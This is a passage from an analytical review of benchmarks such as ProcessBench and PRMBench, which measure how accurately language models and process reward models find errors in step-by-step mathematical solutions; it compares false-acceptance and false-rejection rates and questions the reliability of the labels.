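| Llama-2-70B, trained to check | 68.3% | 26.5% | 53.0% | 20.5% | 62.4 |
| MetaMath-70B | 8.5% | 89.4% | 9.2% | 1.4% | 17.8 |

On school mathematics in CriticBench, two early judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, erred in opposite directions. GPT-3.5 was lenient and accepted most flawed solutions, while GPT-4 was about two and a half times as likely to reject a correct solution as to accept a flawed one.

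Zeng and colleagues give an example of each kind of mistake by GPT-4-Turbo. It rejected a correct solution at the line 112 − 3x = 85, saying it should be 3x = 112 − 85, which is the same equation rearranged. It also accepted a solution that calculated 11/8 of $72 as $90 instead of $99.

The researchers tested MetaMath-70B and two other large models trained to solve mathematics problems. The other two, Mammoth-70B and WizardMath-70B, failed to flag 97.4% and 99.3% of flawed solutions, respectively. All three solved more than three-quarters of ordinary GSM8K problems, so skill at solving did not carry over to checking. WizardMath's figure may be misleading, however. The model also failed to accept 17.6% of correct solutions, and it is unlikely that it really flagged correct work 25 times as often as flawed work. A more likely explanation is that some of its answers were unreadable and were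 counted as failures for both correct and flawed solutions.

Training can also make a judge too quick to reject solutions, as happened with Llama-2-70B. Zeng and colleagues trained it on about 4,000 correct solutions and 5,000 into which GPT-4 had inserted an error. It then rejected 68.3% of correct solutions and 73.5% of flawed ones, so its verdicts carried very little information about whether a solution was correct. Its F1, as Lin and colleagues calculate it, would still be 62.4, far above GPT-3.5's 47.0, although GPT-3.5 gave more correct verdicts (1,701 against 1,609). Claude 2 had some modest skill, but its F1 would be 66.1, below the 68.8 of a judge that rejected every solution.

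In a later version of the benchmark, Zeng and colleagues scored verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts and labels agree. They chose it over F1 and balanced accuracy because many models labeled almost everything correct or almost everything wrong, and it gives such models a score near zero. The trained Llama judge scored 5.8 out of 100.

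## Finding the first error in ProcessBench, from school problems to olympiads

The MR-GSM8K figures come from grade-school problems, so they don't show how a judge's errors change as the mathematics gets harder. ProcessBench sets a similar task using problems from GSM8K (grade school), MATH (competitions), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (olympiads).

### How the researchers built it

Zheng and colleagues took problems from the test sets of these four public datasets and had twelve open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, write solutions. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare the final answers with the reference answers, then balanced each subset between solutions with right and wrong final answers. The GSM8K subset has 200 of each, and the other three have 500 of each, for a total of 3,400 solutions.

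The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an examination. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them the reference solutions but told them to check every step anyway. Three experts read each solution, and a fourth and fifth joined if needed. The researchers dropped any solution on which no three of the five agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, or roughly 1,450, and left 3,400.

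These losses probably make the benchmark easier than the material it came from. Experts who agree that a solution is flawed can still disagree about where it first goes wrong, a problem that doesn't arise with correct solutions. The published error rates therefore measure how well models judge the clearer cases. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost some especially hard problems, and that some labels may still be wrong, particularly at olympiad level.

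| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions | 207 | 594 | 661 | 759 |
| Correct solutions | 193 | 406 | 339 | 241 |
| Average steps, flawed solutions | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Average steps, correct solutions | 5.1 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Share of flawed solutions by models of 70B or more | 18% | 31% | 45% | 47% |
| First three experts agree, flawed solutions | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
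| First three experts agree, correct solutions | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |

In the harder subsets, half the solutions reach the correct final answer, but the experts found wrong steps in many of these, so flawed solutions outnumber correct ones.

### Six judges at the end of 2024

Each cell below gives error accuracy and then correct accuracy, in percent. A low error accuracy can mean false acceptance, mislocation or both.

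| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88.9 / 97.9 | 83.5 / 95.1 | 80.2 / 95.6 | 74.8 / 91.7 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 / 91.2 | 54.4 / 76.6 | 45.8 / 58.4 | 45.2 / 65.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 / 95.3 | 78.1 / 79.3 | 61.4 / 54.6 | 55.7 / 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.8 / 96.9 | 46.3 / 93.1 | 38.7 / 92.6 | 36.6 / 90.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 32.4 / 91.7 | 18.0 / 82.0 | 15.0 / 71.1 | 14.2 / 73.0 |
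| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |

The first four are critic models and the last two are PRMs. Zheng and colleagues trained the last one on the human labels of PRM800K. The results for the two Qwen critics (QwQ and Qwen2.5-72B) come from a vote over eight answers, while those for GPT-4o and o1-mini come from a single answer, so the comparison somewhat favors the Qwen models.

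All six judges do worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K by both measures, but the size of the drop varies widely. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct loses 26 points of error accuracy and 6 of correct accuracy. On Omni-MATH it rejects only one correct solution in eleven but fails to locate nearly two-thirds of the errors. GPT-4o loses about 25 points on each measure. Its false-rejection rate rises from 8.8% on GSM8K to 41.6% on OlympiadBench, and QwQ's rises from 4.7% to 45.4%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering, loses the least overall, with drops of 14 points in error accuracy and 6 in correct accuracy.

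### GPT-4o with a different prompt

GPT-4o's high false-rejection rate depends on how it is prompted. *DeepCritic* tested GPT-4o on the same benchmark with its own prompt, which asks for a critique of each step before the answer. The paper reports that models given the original prompt tended to give a verdict without reasoning first.

| GPT-4o | Error accuracy | Correct accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
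| OlympiadBench, Zheng and colleagues | 45.8 | 58.4 | 51.4 |
| OlympiadBench, *DeepCritic* | 35.3 | 88.4 | 50.5 |
| Omni-MATH, Zheng and colleagues | 45.2 | 65.6 | 53.5 |
| Omni-MATH, *DeepCritic* | 39.2 | 83.8 | 53.4 |

The balanced F1 scores are almost identical, but the false-rejection rate on OlympiadBench is 41.6% in one experiment and 11.6% in the other. The prompt may not be the only reason for this difference, because the two groups also sampled answers differently and may have used different versions of GPT-4o.

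The gap is even wider for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Both experiments used a vote over eight of its answers. It accepted 33.9% of correct OlympiadBench solutions in the original experiment, with an F1 score of 29.7, and 90.9% in *DeepCritic*, with an F1 score of 27.3.

In the *DeepCritic* experiment, GPT-4o's results look more like those of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, its correct accuracy falls 11.5 points, from 95.3% to 83.8%, and its error accuracy falls 18.8 points, from 58.0% to 39.2%. Harder problems lower its scores in both experiments, but the set-up largely determines how much of the decline comes from false rejections.

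### How much of the decline comes from difficulty

The olympiad problems are harder than the school problems, but their solutions are also longer, larger models wrote more of them, and the experts agreed less about them. Any of these differences could lower a judge's scores.

A simple model shows how many of the extra false rejections length alone could explain. Suppose a judge has a fixed chance of objecting to any sound step. GPT-4o accepts 91.2% of correct GSM8K solutions, which have 5.1 steps on average, so that chance would be about 1.8% per step. With the same chance over the 8.7 steps of a correct OlympiadBench solution, it would accept:

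0.912^(8.7 ÷ 5.1) = 85.5%

That gives an expected false-rejection rate of 14.5%. The actual rate is 41.6%.

| Judge | False rejection on GSM8K | Expected on OlympiadBench from length alone | Actual on OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2.1% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3.1% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 4.7% | 7.9% | 12.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 8.3% | 13.7% | 28.9% |
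| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 14.5% | 41.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 4.7% | 7.9% | 45.4% |

The estimate is rough because it uses average lengths and treats steps as independent. It suggests that length explains more than half of o1-mini's small increase and about half of Qwen2.5-72B's, but only a sixth of GPT-4o's and very little of QwQ's.

Longer flawed solutions also have more steps where the first error could be. A judge that picked a step at random would be right about 19% of the time on GSM8K and 11% or 12% on the olympiad subsets, a drop of 7 or 8 points, which is far smaller than Qwen2.5-72B's drop of 26. Most first errors also come early, typically within the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH and the first six on the olympiad subsets, so a judge usually doesn't have to check the whole solution to find them. Flawed Omni-MATH solutions are slightly shorter than flawed OlympiadBench ones, yet all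 six judges have lower error accuracy on Omni-MATH, though the difference is a point or less for GPT-4o and Math-Shepherd.

Differences in which models wrote the solutions are harder to rule out as an explanation. Models with 1.5 billion parameters wrote a third of the flawed GSM8K solutions and none of the olympiad ones. If small models make more obvious mistakes, as Luo and colleagues found with PaLM-2, judges would do better on GSM8K even if its problems were no easier. Breaking down the judges' scores by the model that wrote each solution would settle this, but Zheng and colleagues don't do so.

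We can limit how much of this effect could come from a model judging its own solutions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was both a judge and one of the twelve models that wrote the solutions. It wrote 88 of the 759 flawed solutions on Omni-MATH but only 2 of the 207 on GSM8K. Even if it had missed the error in all 88 of its own Omni-MATH solutions, it would have found only 41% of the errors in the other models' solutions, which is still more than 20 points below its GSM8K score.

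The experts' disagreements provide a rough human comparison. When a solution needed a fourth expert, three of the four gave the answer that became the label, or 75%. When it needed a fifth, the share was 60%. Averaging over all solutions gives the typical expert's agreement with the final labels:

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, flawed solutions | 89.9% | 87.4% | 84.7% | 83.0% |
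| o1-mini, flawed solutions | 88.9% | 83.5% | 80.2% | 74.8% |
| Experts, correct solutions | 98.9% | 97.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| o1-mini, correct solutions | 97.9% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 91.7% |

These figures favor the experts, because their own votes decided the labels and the solutions they disagreed on most were removed from the benchmark. Even so, and with the reference solutions available, the experts scored about 7 points lower on flawed solutions from Omni-MATH than on those from GSM8K. The errors in Omni-MATH solutions, or the steps where they start, must be harder to identify. The six judges' scores fell by two to four times as much.

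Wrong labels can't account for most of the decline. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini matched 74.8% of the labels on flawed solutions, and it would rarely have picked the same wrong step as the experts by chance. Mistaken labels therefore probably affect at most a quarter of these solutions, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct failed on 63% of them. Difficulty is the most likely main cause, though the change of authors could explain an unknown part of the gap between GSM8K and the other subsets.

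### Errors behind right answers

The experts found a wrong step in 521 solutions with right final answers, and the share of such solutions rose from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues found this increase for every model they used to write solutions, and no model stood out as especially prone to such errors, so the increase isn't caused by a change in which models wrote the solutions.

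Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, repeated the check using solutions from a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, to problems from the same four datasets. They randomly selected solutions with correct final answers and had people examine the steps. The share of these solutions with flawed steps again rose with problem difficulty.

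It is less clear what these errors are, because experts could mark a step wrong for either false mathematics or a missing justification, and they didn't have to record which. An olympiad solution that guesses a pattern from small cases and states the right answer without proof could be in the same category as one with wrong algebra. The discards could also have lowered the shares, if experts agreed that a solution with the right answer had an error but disagreed on where.

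Since these cases make up 3% of the flawed solutions on GSM8K and 34% on Omni-MATH, they might explain why error accuracy falls, if judges are easily reassured by a right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues give several PRMs' accuracy on these cases alone. Subtracting them from the totals gives the accuracy on flawed solutions with wrong answers:

| PRM | Final answer | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
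|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Wrong | 47.6% | 37.0% | 30.6% |
| | Right | 50.0% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Wrong | 68.0% | 58.0% | 54.8% |
| | Right | 68.1% | 48.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Wrong | 73.8% | 69.6% | 65.0% |
| | Right | 76.6% | 62.7% | 64.5% |

These three PRMs find errors nearly as often when the final answer is right as when it is wrong, except on OlympiadBench, where the gap is 5 to 10 points. Their accuracy also falls with difficulty when the final answer is wrong, so the growing number of right-answer cases doesn't explain the overall decline. The researchers trained another PRM on Math-Shepherd's labels, which reflect whether a step tends to lead to the right answer. This PRM did much worse on right-answer cases, finding the error in only 9.6% of flawed MATH solutions with right answers, compared with 20.6% of those with wrong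 ones.

The averages that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues publish for these cases are misleading because they give each subset equal weight, although GSM8K has only 7 such solutions and Omni-MATH has 259. Skywork-PRM-7B located the error in 4 of the 7 GSM8K solutions, which raises its average to 27.8%, but its accuracy over all 521 solutions is 16.5%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B located the error in 2 of the 7, and its average is 58.1%, compared with 65.6% over all 521.

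### Results from 2025 and 2026

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from the same Alibaba team as ProcessBench, was the first large improvement among open PRMs. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained it only on solutions for which two automatic labelling methods agreed on the location of the error. Later systems, such as R-PRM and GenPRM, increasingly write out an analysis before each verdict, as critic models do. GPRM (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) does this too, and also takes into account its verdicts on earlier steps and the text of the steps that follow.

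| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 72.0 / 96.4 | 68.0 / 90.4 | 55.7 / 85.5 | 55.2 / 83.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.7 / 97.9 | 74.2 / 88.2 | 67.9 / 82.0 | 64.8 / 78.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepCritic-7B | 60.9 / 94.3 | 64.3 / 84.2 | 52.3 / 72.9 | 48.0 / 71.0 | 66.3 |
| R-PRM-7B | 72.0 / 91.7 | 71.2 / 83.5 | 60.2 / 67.8 | 55.5 / 65.6 | 70.4 |
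| GenPRM-7B | 61.4 / 92.7 | 70.7 / 86.6 | 68.2 / 75.8 | 68.8 / 79.7 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 62.3 / 93.4 | 72.2 / 88.0 | 70.8 / 77.4 | 72.5 / 78.3 | 75.8 |

For GenPRM and GPRM, error accuracy no longer falls with difficulty. GPRM-14B finds the first error in 72.5% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions but only 62.3% of flawed GSM8K ones. It's not clear why these two do so poorly on school problems, where o1-mini found 88.9% of first errors. Their correct accuracy still falls, and GPRM-14B's false-rejection rate rises from 6.6% on GSM8K to 21.7% on Omni-MATH. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern in 2024, when harder problems mainly reduced its error accuracy.

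The trade-off is still favorable by most standards. On Omni-MATH, GPRM-14B locates the error in about 272 more of the 759 flawed solutions than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct does, and wrongly rejects about 30 more of the 241 correct ones. *DeepCritic* reports a similar trade-off from training a single model. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's error accuracy on OlympiadBench from 15.0% to 52.3% and its false-rejection rate from 13.6% to 27.1%.

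Zhang, Jiao and colleagues argue that PRMs often flag an error too early because they judge each step without the later ones. A solution may include a doubtful idea and then correct it, and a PRM that reads only up to the doubtful step may mark it as the first error. In their analysis, a version without access to later steps located the first error in 49.2% of cases, mislocated it in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. Adding the later steps cut mislocations to 15.7%. The chart's caption doesn't name the benchmark, so these shares can't be combined with the table above.

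Except for *DeepCritic*, these are all PRMs, and none of them matches o1-mini's average balanced F1 of 87.9 from 2024. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues list o1-mini among the models that GPRM outperforms, but the score they cite is from PRMBench. On ProcessBench, o1-mini scores 12 points higher than their best model. Their ProcessBench comparison includes only general language models that Zheng and colleagues had tested two years earlier, so the comparison doesn't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

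Two other 2026 papers fit the older pattern. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that a prompted judge found fewer errors on the harder subsets, and that detecting errors was generally harder than recognizing correct solutions. A PRM derived from the judge's assessments, without step labels, raised error accuracy by 13 points on OlympiadBench and 15 on Omni-MATH. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues built a PRM that estimates the chance that each step breaks a valid argument or repairs a broken one. Its balanced F1 falls from 73.5 on GSM8K to 57.1 on Omni-MATH, but they don't give the two accuracies it combines.

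### Unreliable records and overlapping problems

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B got an F1 of 67.3 on MATH when Gan and colleagues ran it, but its developers reported 77.6. On the other three subsets, the two sets of results are within 0.7 points of each other. Gan and colleagues conclude that their own PRM, at 71.5, beats the Qwen model on MATH by 4.2 points, but it would be 6.1 points behind by the developers' figure.

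Copying mistakes have also spread between papers. Zheng and colleagues reported a correct accuracy of 94.6% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on MATH, but Zhang, Zheng and colleagues list it as 83.2% in their table of earlier results, which raises the false-rejection rate from 5.4% to 16.8%. The *GPRM* table, published almost two years later, repeats the wrong number. The F1 printed beside it is 59.4, which matches an error accuracy of 43.3% combined with a correct accuracy of 94.6%; 83.2% would give 57.0. Both later papers also list Skywork-PRM-7B's correct accuracy on MATH as 62.2% instead of 69.2%.

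Some researchers also adjust their judges on part of the benchmark. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes choosing each model's scoring method and threshold by F1 on the GSM8K subset, following Zheng and colleagues. Models adjusted this way therefore have somewhat inflated GSM8K scores.

Overlap with training data is a potential problem for the MATH subset. Gan and colleagues explain that PRM800K uses a version of MATH in which 4,500 of the original test problems were moved to the training set. ProcessBench's MATH problems come from the original test set, so a PRM trained on PRM800K may have been trained on labeled solutions to many of them. Zheng and colleagues removed the shared problems before training their own PRM. Gan and colleagues say they kept a separate set of 500 MATH problems out of training, but they don't mention doing the same for ProcessBench.

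An unusually high score on MATH would not by itself show that overlap between training and test problems had helped. *DeepCritic* has one version trained on PRM800K and one trained on automatically labeled data. The PRM800K version has higher error accuracy on every subset, with the biggest gain on MATH (6.9 points, against 4.4 on GSM8K and less than 3 on the olympiad subsets). Zhang, Zheng and colleagues removed test problems from PRM800K before training a PRM on it, then compared that PRM with one trained on labels from a language model. The biggest difference was again on MATH, at 14.5 points. Training on similar problems could explain both results.

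The risk is more direct for newer models, because the benchmark's solutions and expert labels have been free to download since its release. A developer who collects training data from the web could include them by accident.

The easiest subset, GSM8K, also leaves little room for improvement. o1-mini's balanced F1 there was 93.2, about a point below the 94.2 that the experts' average agreement would give. It rejected 4 of the 193 correct solutions, so its true false-rejection rate on such problems could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. A judge that made half as many of these mistakes would reject only two fewer correct solutions. Omni-MATH leaves more room, with o1-mini at 82.4 and the experts at 88.2, but it has only 241 correct solutions, so any false-rejection rate measured on it is still uncertain by several points.

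## Labelling every step in PRMBench

In PRMBench, the model being tested judges every step, so both error rates for steps follow directly from the published tables. ProcessBench asks only for the first error, so its scores mix cases where the model accepts a wrong solution with cases where it flags the wrong step. The drawback of PRMBench is that GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the errors and also decided which steps they made wrong.

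### How GPT-4o inserted the faults

Song and colleagues took fully correct solutions from PRM800K, filtered out poor ones, and prompted GPT-4o to spoil the rest. Each prompt named one kind of fault and gave worked examples. GPT-4o could change steps, add steps or alter the problem itself, and it had to list the steps that were now wrong. There are eight kinds of fault:

| Fault | What GPT-4o had to insert |
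|---|---|
| Redundancy | A step that the solution does not need |
| Circular logic | Steps that lead back to where they started |
| Counterfactual | A statement that contradicts established facts |
| Contradiction | A step that conflicts with another step |
| Domain inconsistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not in this problem |
| Confident error | A false statement made with unwarranted certainty |
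| Missing condition | Reasoning that ignores a necessary condition |
| Deception | A subtly altered statement that still looks right |

PRMBench includes three faulty versions of the solution to one problem. The problem is to find how many dollars a million lire would be worth, given that in 1992 a scoop of gelato cost 1,200 lire in Italy and $1.50 in the United States. The correct solution divides 1.50 by 1,200 and multiplies by a million to get $1,250. In the redundant version, GPT-4o repeated the division and the multiplication. In the counterfactual version, it added a 10% transaction fee that isn't in the problem and got $1,375. In the confident version, the solution reaches $1,250 and then, "after a closer look", changes it to $12,500.

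Each of the eight fault categories has between 750 and 758 items. A ninth category consists of 165 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, which test whether judges accept different valid routes to the same answer. In total, PRMBench has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels. The published accuracies imply that 15.8% of the steps are flawed.

### What PRMScore rewards

The headline score, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one with correct steps as the positive class and one with flawed steps. Song and colleagues don't give the weights, but their numbers fit an equal split. GPT-4o's two F1 scores are 86.9 and 46.7, for example, and its PRMScore is their mean, 66.8. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a similar benchmark for medical reasoning, prints the formula with equal weights and attributes the same definition to PRMBench:

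PRMScore = ½ × F1 on correct steps + ½ × F1 on flawed steps

With 15.8% of steps flawed, judges that ignore the mathematics would score as follows:

| Strategy | F1 on correct steps | F1 on flawed steps | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every step | 91.4 | 0 | 45.7 |
| Reject every step | 0 | 27.3 | 13.6 |
| Flip a fair coin | 62.7 | 24.0 | 43.4 |
| Flag 15.8% of steps at random | 84.2 | 15.8 | 50.0 |

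Song and colleagues list random guessing at a PRMScore of 50.0, with 50% accuracy on both correct and flawed steps. Flipping a fair coin for each step would give those accuracies, but a PRMScore of only 43.4. The expected score from random flagging is at most 50, reached when the judge flags exactly as many steps as are flawed. A PRMScore well above 50 is therefore evidence of skill, but a score below 50 doesn't rule skill out.

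### Error rates for ten judges

The paper gives each judge's accuracy on correct steps and on flawed steps. Subtracting each from 100% gives the two error rates. The first five judges below are critic models and the rest are PRMs. The table omits Skywork-PRM-7B, for which the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures.

| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 16.9% | 67.8 |
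| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.1% | 66.8 |
| o1-mini | 44.6% | 13.1% | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 50.2% | 11.0% | 68.8 |
| MetaMath-7B | 90.9% | 9.1% | 49.7 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 38.9% | 48.5% | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 61.3% | 6.2% | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.4% | 4.6% | 65.5 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8% | 4.5% | 60.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 87.0% | 5.0% | 54.2 |

PRMBench tested DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini on only 394 items to save money. The critic models saw two worked examples in the prompt, but the examples made little difference. GPT-4o scored 68.1 without them.

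Nine of the ten judges lean towards accepting steps, but it is hard to tell how strongly from their PRMScores. For example, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B score within half a point of each other. On a typical item, with about 11 correct steps and two flawed ones, DeepSeek-R1 would pass 0.8 flawed steps and flag 1.9 correct ones, while the Qwen model would pass 1.3 and flag 0.7.

Math-Shepherd is the exception. It flags 61.1% of flawed steps but also 48.5% of correct ones, and its PRMScore is the lowest in the table. Even MetaMath-7B scores higher, although it flags 9.1% of both flawed and correct steps and so doesn't distinguish between them. Math-Shepherd does distinguish between them to some extent, but correct steps outnumber flawed ones by more than five to one, so its high false-rejection rate lowers its score sharply. A medical PRM tested in *MedPRMBench* has a similar problem.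 It caught 83.8% of flawed steps but scored only 56.1 because it raised so many false alarms.

### Missing conditions and redundant steps

False acceptance varies more between kinds of fault than between many of the judges:

| Share of flawed steps accepted | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Math-Shepherd-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 29.6% | 94.6% | 98.8% | 56.3% |
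| Circular logic | 33.8% | 77.2% | 90.2% | 41.4% |
| Counterfactual | 44.6% | 49.4% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Contradiction | 25.7% | 45.5% | 86.6% | 31.4% |
| Domain inconsistency | 19.6% | 41.3% | 87.8% | 39.5% |
| Confident error | 43.5% | 35.9% | 66.5% | 24.9% |
| Missing condition | 65.3% | 75.9% | 92.9% | 45.5% |
| Deception | 60.7% | 55.7% | 85.1% | 37.2% |

Missing conditions are the hardest fault for all four judges, apart from redundancy and circular logic. In the paper's example, GPT-4o changed |x − 3| = 5 to (√(x − 3))² = 5 but kept the original method, which gives x = 8 and x = −2. The square root requires x to be at least 3, so −2 is not a solution. Each line looks normal, and a judge has to notice a restriction the solution never states.

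GPT-4o detects domain inconsistencies more easily than any other type of error in PRMBench, and some are obvious. For example, one solution to a polynomial problem equates x³ with the cube root of x.

The PRMs do worst on redundant steps, and it is doubtful that these are errors. Song and colleagues write that redundancy does not affect correctness. In the gelato solution, the extra steps correctly redo a division and a multiplication, and many people would call such double-checking good practice. Flagging redundant steps would help someone who wants shorter solutions, but a judge of correctness arguably should not flag any of them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B catches only 5.4% of them.

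The test also favors the critic models here. The researchers prompted them to give each step two scores, one for validity and one for redundancy, and apparently used the redundancy score for these items. Most PRMs give only one score, which is trained to reflect correctness. Math-Shepherd flags 43.7% of the redundant steps and 44.4% of the other steps in the same solutions, so it probably catches redundant steps only by chance.

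PRMBench defines circular logic as a form of redundancy, but its example is a real flaw. The problem gives x² − x − 1 = 0 and asks for the value of x³ − 2x + 1. The altered solution assumes that the value is 2, substitutes, and concludes that it is 2. A checker that accepts this as a derivation is making a mistake. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B catches only 22.8% of circular steps.

The results by fault allow a rough recalculation. Without the redundancy items, the Qwen model's false-acceptance rate falls from 61% to about 57%, while GPT-4o's rises from 42% to 43%. Without the circular items as well, the rates are about 52% and 45%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 7. The Qwen model is still lenient, but the overall rates exaggerate its difference from GPT-4o. With both groups removed, GPT-4o's false-rejection rate also falls, from 17% to 13%, because it flags a third of the good steps in the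 redundant and circular solutions.

### Where the false rejections occur

The 165 fault-free solutions contain no flawed steps, so a judge can lose points on them only by flagging correct ones. If the score for this category is F1 on correct steps alone, which fits the judges' overall rates, it converts into a false-rejection rate:

| Judge | False rejection, all items | False rejection, fault-free solutions |
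|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 48.5% | 24.4% |

All four judges reject correct steps far more often when the solution contains an inserted fault. One reason could be that QwQ writes longer steps that explain more. The labels probably contribute too, since a judge that traces the consequences of a fault will flag some later steps that PRMBench labels as correct.

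GPT-4o's figures show how large this effect might be. On the six kinds of fault other than redundancy and circular logic, it rejects about 13% of correct steps. A little over a third of all the correct steps come after the first fault. If GPT-4o were as accurate before the first fault as it is on fault-free solutions, it would have to reject about 30% of the correct steps after the fault. Many of those rejections might count as right under the Hard2Verify rule for steps that depend on a mistake. The PRMBench rate is therefore a poor guide to how often GPT-4o would object to a fully correct solution.

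### Early and late errors

Inserted errors are most common at step 5 and gradually become rarer after that. Song and colleagues plotted how often judges caught errors at each position from step 2 to step 11. The commercial language models did about equally well at every position, while PRMs such as Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B did better on later errors.

The results by position don't separate the effect of position from that of the kind of fault, and the two are related. Circular logic first appears around step 5 on average, missing conditions around step 6 and confident errors around step 11. ReasonEval-7B catches 13.6% of circular steps, 15.4% of those with missing conditions and 29.0% of confident errors. It could therefore seem to improve at later steps only because the faults it catches more often come later. GPT-4o, by contrast, catches more circular steps than confident errors.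 Comparing positions within a single kind of fault would show whether position itself matters.

### How reliable the labels are

Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or equivalent qualifications checked 10% of the items. They judged over 92% of the alterations to be reasonable and over 98% to be different from the original. If the sample is typical, up to 8% of the items, or nearly 500, have an unsuitable alteration. The check did not cover the labels of individual steps, because the volunteers were told to judge whether the altered solution was plausible, wrong, and wrong in the intended way, but not whether GPT-4o had listed the right steps.

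Some of those lists may be wrong. The redundant gelato solution was one of the worked examples used to teach GPT-4o the task. That example's list of faulty steps includes the two repeated calculations, but also the line "That's the final answer", which was in the original solution and which the accompanying explanation doesn't mention.

Song and colleagues also print four judges' scores for the solution that works with a sum of sines instead of a product. Several of the steps that count as wrong, 8 to 15, are true:

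- Step 9 states the formula correctly.
- Steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly to the angles π/8 and 3π/8.
- Step 12 miscalculates the result, and step 13 repeats the wrong value.
- Step 14 says, correctly, that this doesn't help with the product.
- Step 15 gives the right final answer, 1/8, without deriving it.

Gemini 2.0 Thinking accepted steps 9, 11, 12, 13 and 14, which PRMBench counts as five false acceptances. Only steps 12 and 13 are mathematically false. The other three are true but belong to a useless detour, so accepting them is an error only if "wrong" includes unhelpful steps. All four judges flagged step 16, a closing remark that the benchmark labels as correct, and each flag counted as a false rejection.

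PRMBench could also inherit labelling errors from PRM800K, its source material. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) points out that PRM800K's annotators needed only 75% agreement with reference labels to qualify, and concludes that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. That is a worst case, because 75% was the minimum for annotators, not their average. But any mistake they missed would carry over into PRMBench as a "correct" step, and a judge that found it would be penalized.

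Pandit and colleagues question whether inserted errors are realistic. The results don't consistently show that such errors are also easier to find than natural ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flags the first faulty step in about 58% of PRMBench items, averaged over the six kinds of fault other than redundancy and circular logic. On ProcessBench's MATH subset, where models made the errors themselves, it identifies the first error in 74%, even though that task also requires it to accept every earlier step. GPT-4o's figures are 59% and 54%. The inserted faults therefore seem harder to find than natural ones for the Qwen model but not for GPT-4o.

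### The human score

Human volunteers scored 83.8, compared with 68.8 for the best judges in the paper. A judge that misjudged one in ten correct steps and one in ten flawed steps would score about the same as the volunteers. The paper doesn't report the volunteers' error rates separately for correct and flawed steps, so they could have been lenient, strict or neither.

The human score of 83.8 comes from three volunteers who checked 450 items, 50 from each category. Each volunteer handled three categories, so differences in score between categories may reflect differences between the volunteers. On the fault-free solutions the human score was 96.2, which implies that the volunteer rejected about 7% of correct steps. GPT-4o rejected fewer than 2%. The human advantage over the models must therefore come from the solutions with inserted faults. On redundancy, for example, the human score was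 80.2, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 50.4. A more careful reader could probably score higher than 83.8 overall.

### Newer results

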